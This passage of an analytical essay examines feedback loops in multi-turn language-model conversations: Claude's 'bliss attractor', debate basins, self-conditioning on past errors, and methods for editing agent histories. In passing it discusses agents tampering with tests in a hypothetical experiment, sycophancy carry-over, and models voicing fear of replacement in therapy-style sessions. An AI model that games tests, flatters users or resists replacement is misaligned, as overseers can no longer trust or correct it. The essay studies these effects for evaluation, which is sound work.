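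For Mythos Preview, the fall partly reflects the choice of categories. Its most common topic, at 50 per cent, was uncertainty, particularly about its own experiences. It typically opened by asking the other copy for an unrehearsed description of its experience. Someone else might well have classified many of these conversations as about consciousness.

The endings changed more clearly. Thirty-two per cent of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. Anthropic reports that this ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. With 200 conversations per model, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent, which would still be a large drop. Sonnet 4.6 instead ended 66 per cent of its conversations in exchanges of single emojis, and Opus 4.6 ended 57 per cent that way. In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's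 conversations, the copies were still coherent at the end but kept repeating themselves about being unable to stop.

Because Anthropic used the same set-up for every model, these differences must come mostly from the models. But the conversations don't test whether a model returns to the same pattern after a disturbance, and 30 turns are too few to show whether an ending would last for 300. Newer results are hard to find. The tables of contents in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) list no section on self-interactions.

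### Twenty debates per model

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied models from a wider range of companies and gave them topics to discuss. Two copies of a model debated one of 20 topics, such as school uniforms, zoos or the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one copy in favor and the other opposed. The main comparison included eight models, though Claude Opus 4.5 had only ten turns because of its cost.

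To compare the endings, Ko and Geiping converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style. They subtracted the average for the topic, so that what remained was mostly how a model wrote and not what the debate was about. Each final message then became a point, and each model had a cloud of such points. If $s_{A,i}$ are model $A$'s $n_A$ points and $\mu_A$ is their centre, the spread of the cloud is

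$$W(A) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i \lVert s_{A,i} - \mu_A \rVert^2$$

Their basin separation score divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's points by this spread:

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \frac{1}{W(A)}\;\min_{B \neq A}\;\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i,j}\lVert s_{A,i} - s_{B,j}\rVert^2$$

Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 to mean that a model's basin is separate from its nearest neighbour. The algebra does not support this. The average squared distance between two clouds is always the sum of their two spreads and the squared distance between their centres, so

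$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = 1 + \min_{B \neq A}\frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

No score can fall below 1, and two identical clouds would score 2. The score depends on how spread out the clouds are as well as on the distance between their centres. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are each other's nearest neighbours, so that distance is the same for both, but Gemini Flash scores 4.08 and GPT-4o mini 2.05 because Gemini Flash's cloud is half as spread out. The distance between the centres contributes only 1.09 of Gemini Flash's 4.08.

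Low scores don't prove that the clouds overlap either, because two broad clouds in 384 dimensions can be fully separated along one direction. Ko and Geiping's other check is sounder. They projected the points onto two dimensions and measured how much closer each point was to its own model's points than to those of the next nearest model, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The average was only 0.066, but randomly shuffled labels would rarely produce a score that high ($p < 0.001$). So the final messages do differ depending on which model wrote them, though only slightly by this measure.

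Such a mark is still not a basin, because endpoints can cluster without any attraction. Suppose one number summarises a model's style, and two models start at 0 and run for 20 turns. Model P adds 0.5 each turn, whatever the current value, and ends at 10. Model Q follows the earlier rule $x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + 2$ and ends at 9.9. With a little random variation, both produce tight, repeatable clusters near 10. If a tester adds 3 to the number at turn 10, P ends at 13 because nothing pulls it back, while Q ends at 10.2. Only Q has an attractor, and the tester could not tell this from the endpoints of undisturbed runs.

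Ko and Geiping's checks do not settle the matter. They replaced the supporter and opponent with two neutral discussants, and the models still moved into separate regions, so the assigned roles are unlikely to have created the differences. They also repeated some debates with three random seeds and got similar endings, but P would also produce similar endings. Neither check pushed a conversation off course partway through.

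The change in spread over time is better evidence, since an attractor should draw different debates together. From the first turn to the last, the spread across topics shrank by 40 per cent for Gemini Flash, 37 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 13 per cent for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five models, by between 31 and 159 per cent. Ko and Geiping describe the regions as broad and dependent on the topic, which may be right, but these five models' conversations were still spreading out at turn 20 and had not visibly settled.

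### When different models meet

Ko and Geiping then paired different models and compared each one's final message with its ending on the same topic in debate with its own copy. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the endings of models $A$ and $B$ with their own copies, and let $m_{A|B}$ be $A$'s ending when it debated $B$. The partner's pull on $A$ is the share of the way from $s_A$ to $s_B$ that $A$ moved:

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

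A value of 0 means that $A$ did not move towards its partner, and 1 means that it moved all the way. Average pulls ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. On average, the two models finished 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated its own copy. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano finished 68 per cent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash finished slightly further apart.

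The pull can be positive even when partners have no effect on each other. Suppose $A$'s debate with its own copy happened to end unusually far from $B$. A second debate would probably end closer to $A$'s average, and therefore closer to $B$, regardless of $A$'s partner. If the squared distance between the two models' average endings is 1 and each model's endings have a run-to-run variance of 0.5, the formula gives a pull of about 0.25 even if neither model influences the other. Ko and Geiping report no correction for this. The reduction in distance is stronger evidence that the models influence each other, because chance variation affects the distance equally in both kinds of debate and so does not create the same bias.

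The influence was often lopsided. Ko and Geiping subtract one partner's pull from the other's to measure which model moved more. Nemotron moved towards Claude Haiku by 0.54 more than Haiku moved towards Nemotron, and Haiku's gaps with GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash were nearly as large. Chance variation would tend to make the more variable model appear to move more. Haiku's endings varied more across topics than those of GPT-4o mini or Gemini Flash, so this bias probably does not explain its influence over them. Haiku also commented on the conversation itself more than the other models did, and its partners picked up the habit.

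Haiku's advantage over Qwen 3.5 was only 0.04, which is within the margin of error, so the results don't clearly support Ko and Geiping's statement that Haiku dominated all its partners. They also describe GPT-4.1 nano as especially malleable, but it appears in only one pairing, with another OpenAI model.

Mixed debates also moved models in directions unrelated to the partner's usual ending, by an average of 0.82 of the distance between the two models' own endings. Most of this movement was ordinary variation between topics. The average was already 0.75 when Ko and Geiping replaced the mixed-debate endings with the same model's endings from debates with its own copy on other topics. The excess is small but statistically clear and comes mainly from Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5.

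Testing whether a conversation returns to its usual course requires a temporary disturbance, but in these debates the different partner influences the model until the last turn. One could instead let a model talk to a different partner for five turns and then bring back its own copy.

### Explanations of the blissful state

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the bliss state to a small bias that is repeatedly amplified. It compares the conversations to an image generator that keeps redrawing its own output, so that a bias too slight to notice in one picture eventually produces a caricature. On this account, Claude leans slightly towards spiritual subjects, and each copy builds on what the other just wrote.

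A simple model shows what the account needs. Let $x$ be the amount of spiritual language in a message, and let

$$x(t+1) = g\,x(t) + b$$

where $b$ is the amount a model adds unprompted and $g$ is the share of its partner's that it passes on. For $g$ below 1, the conversation settles at $b/(1-g)$. With $b = 0.01$, the final level is 0.02 if $g = 0.5$ and 0.2 if $g = 0.95$. The same small bias can therefore fade into the background or become ten times as prominent, depending on how strongly the copies respond to each other.

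Another explanation attributes more of the effect to the character that training produced. If Opus 4 is already strongly inclined to discuss consciousness and express warmth, $b$ is large and the feedback loop contributes less. Anthropic states that it did not intentionally train the model for the blissful state, but training meant to make a model curious and kind could still have had this side effect. A third possibility is that the effect depends on the partner being identical. Two copies share interests and a style, so each responds favorably to the other's habits and neither is likely to change the subject. In the simple model, an identical partner would raise $g$.

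These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Test | Strong trained tendency | Amplified small bias | Need for an identical partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect first replies to many open-ended prompts | Spiritual themes are already common | Spiritual themes are rare | Spiritual themes are rare |
| Insert one mildly spiritual message | Little change, as the themes are there anyway | Later messages become steadily more spiritual | The same, but only if the message is in the model's own style |
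| Substitute another model that is equally agreeable | Bliss still appears | Bliss appears if the new partner builds on what it reads | Bliss disappears |

Opus 4's copies began discussing consciousness almost at once, so that subject needed little amplification. The Sanskrit and the silence came much later, which suggests that they depended on the accumulated conversation. The change between model generations shows that training matters, though training could have altered either $b$ or $g$.

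The claim that the attractor requires an identical partner looks weakest. The safety tests sometimes reached bliss even though the auditor and the model under test had different roles. Ko and Geiping's debates, some of which paired different models, also became friendlier over time. Average agreement, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, while the share of rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 per cent. Mirroring may still contribute, since the debates did not turn mystical and a model might go further or faster with its own copy. Replacing one copy with a different model in the original Opus 4 set-up would show how much difference an identical partner makes.

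### Why the wiring is part of the attractor

In an unforced loop, an attractor depends on both the model's one-step response and how the scaffold builds the next context. Changing either can move or remove the attractor, so loops with the same one-step response can settle differently.

The paraphrase experiments show how much the setup of the loop can affect the result. When Wang and colleagues alternated between four models during a run, the two-step cycle persisted, so it was not specific to any one of them. But when they gave the model the previous version as well as the current one and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle became three steps long. The most recent wording the model could reuse was now the one from three rounds earlier. The scaffold normally generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable, and choosing one at random instead weakened the cycle.

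When Anthropic changed the scaffold to let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the blissful, mystical stage. Being unable to stop may also explain the emoji exchanges of later models and Mythos Preview's circular goodbyes, since a scaffold that requires 30 turns makes each copy answer a farewell with another message.

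A conversation between two assistants also has no user. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a forum post about 30-turn conversations between copies, describes how a pair of GPT-5.2s kept refining a plan called a "Growth Contract". One copy asked for the function, domain and constraint it needed to tailor the plan, and the other replied that it could not supply them. A human user could have provided these details or ended the conversation.

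## Experiments that cut or edit the feedback

Conversations between copies of an agent show how feedback loops tend to develop, but they rarely show which part of the loop is responsible. With software agents, a tester can investigate this more directly by pausing a run, copying the agent's state, changing one thing in the copy and resuming both versions.

The copies must match in everything else that affects later turns, including notes, files and any outside service the agent uses. If both copies write to the same database, each will read the other's changes. The tester must also restart each version many times, because random sampling alone can make identical copies behave differently. Four designs follow from this.

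| Design | Held fixed | Effect it estimates | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent's past outputs | Other people's messages and the length of the context | Having written one thing instead of another | Edits that clash with the rest of the context, or that the model recognises |
| Reset the context | Weights, instructions and the next question | The whole accumulated history, including its length | Surviving notes or files, and messages that refer to deleted text |
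| Replay one agent's inputs to another | The sequence of inputs | Whether it matters that the inputs respond to the agent | Inputs that make no sense after the second agent's outputs |
| Add random input | Nothing in a single run, but a coin toss makes the groups alike on average | The input's average effect in the contexts that arise | Effects of one addition that last until the next |

### Errors written into a running sum

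Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, edited conversation histories to find out why language models make more mistakes as a task goes on. The opening prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistakes come from carrying out these simple steps.

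Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and all but the smallest almost always got the first total right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. A constant success rate of 95.5 per cent per turn would give about the same result ($0.955^{15} = 0.50$), so this doesn't show that the model gets worse during a run. They therefore also measured *turn accuracy*, which counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

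In an ordinary run, the model's past errors accumulate as the context grows, so either could cause a drop in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in the format of the model's own replies, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy after an error-free history is lower than at turn 1, the longer context caused the drop. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the model is responding to the errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

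They found both effects. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after an error-free history, and their accuracy dropped further with each increase in the history's error rate. Length alone had less effect on larger models, and those with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell as the error rate rose, so size did not prevent self-conditioning.

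When Qwen3 models reasoned at length before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in its context. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Every word the user had sent was still in the context, so a model that reasoned first could in principle work out the total without relying on its old answers.

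Gemma 3 models, which are ordinary models, still became less accurate as errors accumulated in the history when they were asked to think step by step and the history included reasoning. Such histories are also hard to edit. Changing only the final answers leaves correct reasoning followed by wrong totals, and the model may be reacting to that contradiction. Sinha and colleagues instead used a program to generate faulty reasoning that matched the wrong totals, but the reasoning could contain an error in either the lookup or the addition, and a full experiment would have to control both.

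### Where thinking helps less

Past errors still reduce thinking models' accuracy on some tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems with one or two failed attempts in the context. They told the models to check each attempt before writing a new solution. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78 per cent with no attempt in the context to 43 per cent with one failed attempt. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

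The most capable models lost less accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on the 2024 problems and fell from 87.5 to 81.7 per cent on the 2025 problems, though these sets contained only 10 and 13 problems. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not restore the lost accuracy in most tests. In the Game of 24, solutions written with the failed attempt were also closer to it in structure than solutions written without it.

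The failed attempts came from three strong open models that Cheng and colleagues chose for each task, so most of this is evidence about errors in the context, whoever made them. In a separate test, they had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own work, and its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved accuracy. This may differ from the running-sum result because of how the model uses its earlier answers. Thinking seems to help most when the model can ignore those answers and start again, but many jobs require it to build on them.

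### Starting afresh at every question

A reset removes the whole history. Sinha and colleagues instead kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer. Dropping older turns works for their task, a running sum, because the last total contains everything the next step needs. A coding agent left with only its last two turns might have no record of what it was repairing.

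In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) compared full conversation histories with resets in 200 sessions. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini answered questions about themselves, as therapy clients in half the sessions and in an ordinary interview in the other half. In half the sessions of each kind, the model kept the whole conversation, and in the rest it got each question in a fresh context. The researchers counted recurring themes in the answers, such as training as punishment and the fear of replacement.

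Keeping the history made little difference to the average over whole sessions, but it changed the trend within them. The average gap on the index of these themes was 0.13 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The number of themes rose by 0.044 per question with the history kept and fell by 0.037 with resets. The fall shows the effect of the changing questions alone, so the effect of the history is the difference, 0.081 themes per question. If the two trends started at the same level, they would be about 0.7 themes apart nine questions later.

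The first answers in both kinds of session contained 2.33 themes on average. Khadangi and colleagues treat this match as evidence that the pattern does not depend on history. The average supports their claim because it shows that the themes appear before any history exists. The match is not further evidence, because both kinds of session have the same context at the first question, so their first answers can differ only by chance.

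Resets also remove length and content together, whereas the running-sum experiment varied them separately. Replacing the old replies with irrelevant text of the same length avoids this problem. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried this on real conversations between people and chatbots in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* An automated judge found that in 104 of 729 replies, GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from earlier replies, such as a false fact or a piece of code. For the three most common kinds of fault, 96 cases in all, they replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages or code, and the fault disappeared in every case.

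Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the old replies matters more than the length of the context. That is probably right, but the test favours their conclusion because a false fact cannot carry over from a passage that does not contain it. They also selected the 96 cases for their faults, and some of the replies might have had none on a second try with the original history. Generating the replies again with that history unchanged would show how many.

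Deleting an agent's replies does not remove all their influence, because the user's messages may depend on them. In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, the user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." If the tester deletes the list of references, the complaint still reveals that a list existed and that its second item was faulty. The complaint is also self-caused input, but deleting it would change the request the model has to answer.

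### When one answer predicts the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested whether a model's conversation history affects its later answers, mostly without editing that history. They built 20-question conversations from six sets of test questions, placing similar questions next to each other, and recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour its set tested for. Two sets tested for hallucination (giving a false answer), two for refusal, and two for sycophancy (deferring to the user instead of to the facts). They ran 100 conversations per set with each of three openly available models.

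Their first measure uses only the answers. Let $+$ mean that the behaviour occurs in an answer and $-$ that it does not. The *trace* is the sum of the probabilities of staying in each state:

$$\text{trace} = P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -)$$

If the previous answer gives no information about the next, the trace is 1. The trace minus 1 equals $P(+\mid+) - P(+\mid-)$, which is how much more likely the behaviour is after an answer that showed it than after one that did not. On one refusal set, for example, the models refused 90 per cent of the time after a refusal and 33 per cent after a non-refusal, which gives a trace of 1.57.

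The second measure uses the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers the network computes internally, at the first token of each answer. Simhi and colleagues averaged these states separately for answers with and without the behaviour and measured the angle between the two averages. A large angle means the network represents the two cases very differently.

| Behaviour | Trace, similar questions | Trace, shuffled questions | Angle, similar questions |
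|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.09 and 1.04 | 34° to 67° |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.12 and 1.06 | 15° to 28° |
| Hallucination | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.00 and 1.01 | 6° to 14° |

Refusal persisted most and hallucination least. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the rankings by trace and by angle correlated at 0.78. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the conversation jumped between topics, the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, while the angles hardly changed. The network still separated refusing from not refusing, but one answer was no longer a good predictor of the next.

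Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a carry-over effect that depends on a coherent conversation. The similarity of the questions alone could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a model has no memory, refuses 90 per cent of questions about weapons and 30 per cent of questions about medicine, and each conversation stays on one of these topics. A refusal then makes it more likely that the topic is weapons, and so that the next answer is also a refusal. With equal numbers of conversations on each topic, the trace is 1.38. Shuffling the questions lowers it to exactly 1.

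One of their checks deals with this problem by comparing answers to the same question after different previous answers. They ran it only on Llama 3.1 8B. The trace was 1.17 and 1.05 for the refusal sets, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 for both hallucination sets. Some carry-over seems to remain when the question is fixed, but it is small, and refusal no longer clearly shows the most. The earlier parts of the conversations could still differ. A tester could remove that confound by randomly swapping in a refusal or an answer before the same question.

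### History and input together

A tester can also toss a coin to decide whether the agent receives an outside message, such as an angry complaint. Comparing the agent's next outputs in runs with and without the complaint gives its immediate effect. Comparing how the runs end gives its total effect, including any later effects of the agent's first reaction.

Repeating the toss at every turn gives more data, but a complaint at turn 3 may still affect the agent at turn 8. The tester has to model such lasting effects or use only one toss per run. Leaving out runs that end early can also bias the result. If complaints make the most easily provoked agents stop early, the remaining agents will look calmer than the full group would have.

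The most informative experiment varies both the history and the input. For example, a tester could prepare four groups of runs and record how often the agent tampers with a test in each group.

| | Neutral input | Provoking input |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral history | 10% | 20% |
| Agent's own history | 30% | 70% |

The agent's own history raises the rate by 20 percentage points when the input is neutral and by 50 when it is provoking. Provoking input adds 10 points without that history and 40 with it. Together they raise the rate from 10 to 70 per cent. Of those 60 points, history alone accounts for 20 and input alone for 10, and the other 30 appear only when both are present. As with the doubling system, no single share of the total can be assigned to the history.

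The average effect depends on the mix of cases, as it did with the reminder not to change tests. It is 35 percentage points if half the inputs are provoking, but 23 if only one in ten is. Ratios look steadier in this example, because the history multiplies the rate by 3 with neutral input and by 3.5 with provoking input. A tester might find the ratio more useful, although the pattern can't hold everywhere, since a rate of 40 per cent cannot triple.

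Joint effects take more data to measure than separate ones. With 100 runs in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 30-point joint effect is about 16 points either way. The tester should also use many different histories of each kind, because a hundred restarts from one transcript would give a precise result for that transcript but might reveal little about the agent's histories in general.

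The result also depends on what counts as a "neutral history". An empty context, an error-free history of the same length and irrelevant text are all reasonable choices, but each measures a different effect.

### Replaying one agent's inputs to another

In animal psychology, a *yoked control* separates the effect of receiving certain events from the effect of controlling them. One animal can end a mild shock by pressing a lever. A second animal gets the same shocks at the same times, but its lever does nothing. If the two later behave differently, the shocks alone cannot explain the difference.

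The same design works for agents. A first coding agent works normally while the scaffold records every message and test report it receives. A second agent, with the same model and task, then gets those inputs in the same order, whatever it does. If the second agent gives up or tampers with tests more often, this may be because its work makes no difference to the reports it receives.

Detailed inputs stop making sense when they are replayed to a second agent. A report about a function that the second agent never wrote would reveal the replay, or at least confuse the agent. The design suits inputs that could follow almost any output, such as replies from a user who only says "better" or "worse".

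Even then, the same message arrives in different contexts. The first agent receives "worse" just after a poor reply, when its context may already contain a mistake, while the second may receive it after a good reply. If the second agent reacts differently, the difference could come from this mismatch at a single turn rather than from a general effect of lacking control. Replaying the first agent's outputs along with its inputs removes the mismatch, but if both agents use the same model, they then have the same context and there is nothing to compare. If they use different models, the replay compares their one-step responses to the same history, as Szeider's rating test did.

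Experiments that rerun recorded conversations are often replays, even if researchers don't call them that. In one version of their experiment, Huang and colleagues fed each model's own replies back to it but kept the original users' messages, which responded to a different chatbot. The models often did about as well without their earlier replies as with them. This may be partly because the users were discussing text that the models had not written. If so, a model's own replies would matter more in a live conversation.

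### An agent's own words as evidence

These experiments show that a model's past text can affect what it does next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect errors when this happens. A model that learns by predicting people's actions learns to treat those actions as evidence of what the people knew. When the model acts for itself, it can treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even though they aren't based on any such knowledge.

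Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of these choices without being told where the prize was. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly conclude that the prize is there. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, although the chance is only one half.

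Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the choice of box. Seeing an expert's choice calls for the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, but making a choice in ignorance should leave the probabilities as they were:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the agent set itself, so the hidden fact did not influence it. The agent can still learn from what happens next. If it opens the box and finds a frog, that is good evidence about where the prize is.

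A second example shows how the mistake grows in a loop. One of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the rest pay out 25 per cent of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. When the expert chooses machine 3, a model learning from the expert multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best, rather than any one other machine, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A loss on machine 3 should divide those odds by 3. If the model counts its own choice as evidence in the same way, choosing machine 3 and losing still doubles the odds in its favour.

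In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations of this mistake, the model played the same wrong machine for 18 turns in a row and won only 5 times in 20. In the three runs where they treated the model's choices as its own actions, it tried more machines and mostly settled on the best one by the end.

The coding agent's comment about UTC could have worked the same way. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the stored dates are in UTC, and that programmers write such a comment nine times as often when it is true as when it is false. If the agent treats its own comment as a programmer's, the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5 and its confidence rises to 93 per cent, though it has learned nothing. The agent might recognise its own message from a role header, but it later reads the comment as part of a file, where no header marks the comment as its own.

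Self-conditioning may have a similar explanation. A history full of wrong totals looks like the work of someone careless, and a model that continues in the same manner will make more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors.

We can't tell from Ortega and colleagues' argument how often current models make this mistake. They note that the mistake matters little when other observations reveal the hidden fact, as printing the database settings would have done. Training can also teach a model to discount its own actions as evidence, for instance by having an expert show what they would have done after each of the model's choices. One could test for the problem by placing the same unsupported claim in the agent's own earlier turn, a user's message or a file, and comparing how confidently the agent relies on it in each case.

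### Histories the agent did not write

Edited histories can be criticised as unnatural. The model may detect the edits, or respond differently to the edited text without detecting them. Either could change the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the concern is justified. They collected low-stakes choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, that a model consistently answered the same way, then inserted text that made it seem to argue for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where it was inserted. It never identified its own text as foreign. Stronger prompting raised detection to 95 per cent for inserted reasoning.

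Asking the model whether it noticed the inserted text is not a sufficient check. When the text was a whole earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging the text in 28 per cent of cases, and flagged the text but went along with it in 4 per cent. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual one. A model that returns to its usual answer may therefore just disagree with the inserted one.

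Denials of authorship can be unreliable too. In records of coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful runs, as it did with other models' runs. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the text as their own. Testers need to compare edited histories with unedited ones that have passed through the same software.

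A model can also respond differently to its own text without reporting anything. *From Simulation to Enaction* compared how five assistant models responded to answers written by themselves and by each other. Every model was more certain of the next token when reading its own answer. The difference was largest in models with about 70 billion weights and almost absent in those with about 2 billion. A base version of Llama, without assistant training, showed no difference. Another model's work is therefore a poor substitute for an agent's own history, even if the content is similar.

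The running-sum experiment is less open to this objection than most. Each reply is a bare number in a fixed format, so there is little style to recognise. The error-free histories are also as artificial as the faulty ones, so comparing the two should cancel any general effect of artificial text. A model could still detect the edit from the wrong totals, particularly if it would rarely make so many mistakes itself.

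For richer outputs, a tester can measure how much editing alone changes behaviour by replacing some of the agent's messages with paraphrases. If behaviour changes as much after a paraphrase as after the edit being tested, the experiment has not isolated the effect of the content.

The tester can also avoid writing any text for the agent. The software draws many outputs from one saved context, and the tester sorts them by whether they contain, say, an unsupported claim about UTC. The agent then continues from each output as in a normal run. Because all the outputs came from the same context, only chance determined which ones contained the claim. The claim may still come with other features, such as a more confident tone, so comparing runs with and without it measures the effect of the whole output. Rare behaviour also requires many draws. If 2 per cent of outputs contain the claim, collecting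 100 of them takes about 5,000 draws.

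## Predicting behaviour in a different loop

Testers usually study an agent in a loop they built, with a scripted user, a saved context or a second copy of the model. Customers run the agent in other loops. Only some measurements carry over to those loops, as a small calculation shows.

### One agent in three loops

Suppose an agent writes a hostile reply with probability 0.95 after a hostile message and 0.02 after a calm one, and nothing else in the context matters. After a hostile reply, the next message the agent reads is hostile with probability $r$. After a calm reply, the next message is always calm. If $h$ is the long-run share of hostile replies, then a share $rh$ of the messages is hostile, so

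$$h = 0.95\,rh + 0.02\,(1 - rh), \qquad h = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.93\,r}$$

The two one-step probabilities predict how often the agent is hostile in each of three loops. If it reads only its own replies, $r = 1$ and it is hostile 28.6 per cent of the time. If its partner returns hostility half the time and is otherwise calm, $r = 0.5$ and the figure is 3.7 per cent. If its partner is always calm, the figure is 2 per cent.

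A long-run figure alone is not enough to predict any of the others. For comparison, a second agent is hostile with probability 0.5 after a hostile message and 0.2 after a calm one.

| What the agent reads | Agent with 0.95 and 0.02 | Agent with 0.5 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last reply | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| A partner who returns half its hostility | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| A partner who is always calm | 2% | 20% |

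A tester who ran each agent on its own replies and reported only the average would call them equally hostile. The tester could tell them apart from the transcripts, because the first agent's hostile spells last 20 replies on average and the second's last two. Counting how often a hostile reply follows a hostile message, and how often one follows a calm message, would give the one-step probabilities.

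Even complete transcripts are not enough to predict behaviour in a different loop if the partner is always calm, because they don't show how the agent replies to hostile messages. With only such transcripts, the first agent's 2 per cent rate of hostile replies would fit any long-run rate from 2 to 100 per cent once the agent reads its own replies.

Short runs can also mislead. If the first agent starts with a calm message and then reads its own replies, its chance of hostility rises from 2 per cent at the first reply to 15 per cent at the tenth and 28 per cent at the fiftieth.

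The precision the tester needs depends on the loop. If the true probability of a hostile reply to a hostile message were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the figure for the agent reading its own replies would rise from 28.6 to 40 per cent, but the figure with the partner who returns half the hostility would rise only from 3.7 to 3.8 per cent. Estimating a probability of 0.95 to within 0.02 takes about 460 replies to hostile messages.

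The calculation also requires that the weights and sampling settings stay the same, that the tester knows the partner's rule, and that the agent's reply depends only on whether the latest message was hostile or calm. The last condition is the hardest to meet with a language model. Suppose an agent responds with hostility to 60 per cent of isolated hostile messages, but to 97 per cent of those that follow another hostile message. A tester who inserted single hostile messages into calm conversations would measure 60 per cent and predict that 4.8 per cent of the agent's replies would be hostile when it reads its own output. The true figure is 29.6 per cent. The running-sum experiments showed that real models do respond to more than the latest message.

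### How errors add up over a run

A tester never knows the one-step response exactly. The *total variation* distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the tester's estimate of the response is within total variation distance $e$ of the truth in every context the run reaches, and the tester knows exactly how the rest of the loop works. Then the predicted distribution of $T$-step histories is off by at most $Te$ in the same distance.

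To see why, suppose the real agent and the tester's model of it run side by side, using the same random draws wherever possible. As long as the two histories match, the next outputs differ with probability at most $e$. The probability that the histories differ at any point in $T$ steps is therefore at most $Te$. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the predicted probability of any event in the run, such as the agent deleting a file, is off by at most 10 percentage points. With $e = 0.01$, the bound is 100 points, which any prediction would satisfy.

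A less encouraging result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitator's extra cost can grow with the square of the run's length. Here $e$ is the average chance that the imitator departs from the expert in situations the expert reaches, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

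$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.01$, the extra term is 100, as much as a run of 100 steps can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore caps the extra cost at the length of the run, which these values just reach.

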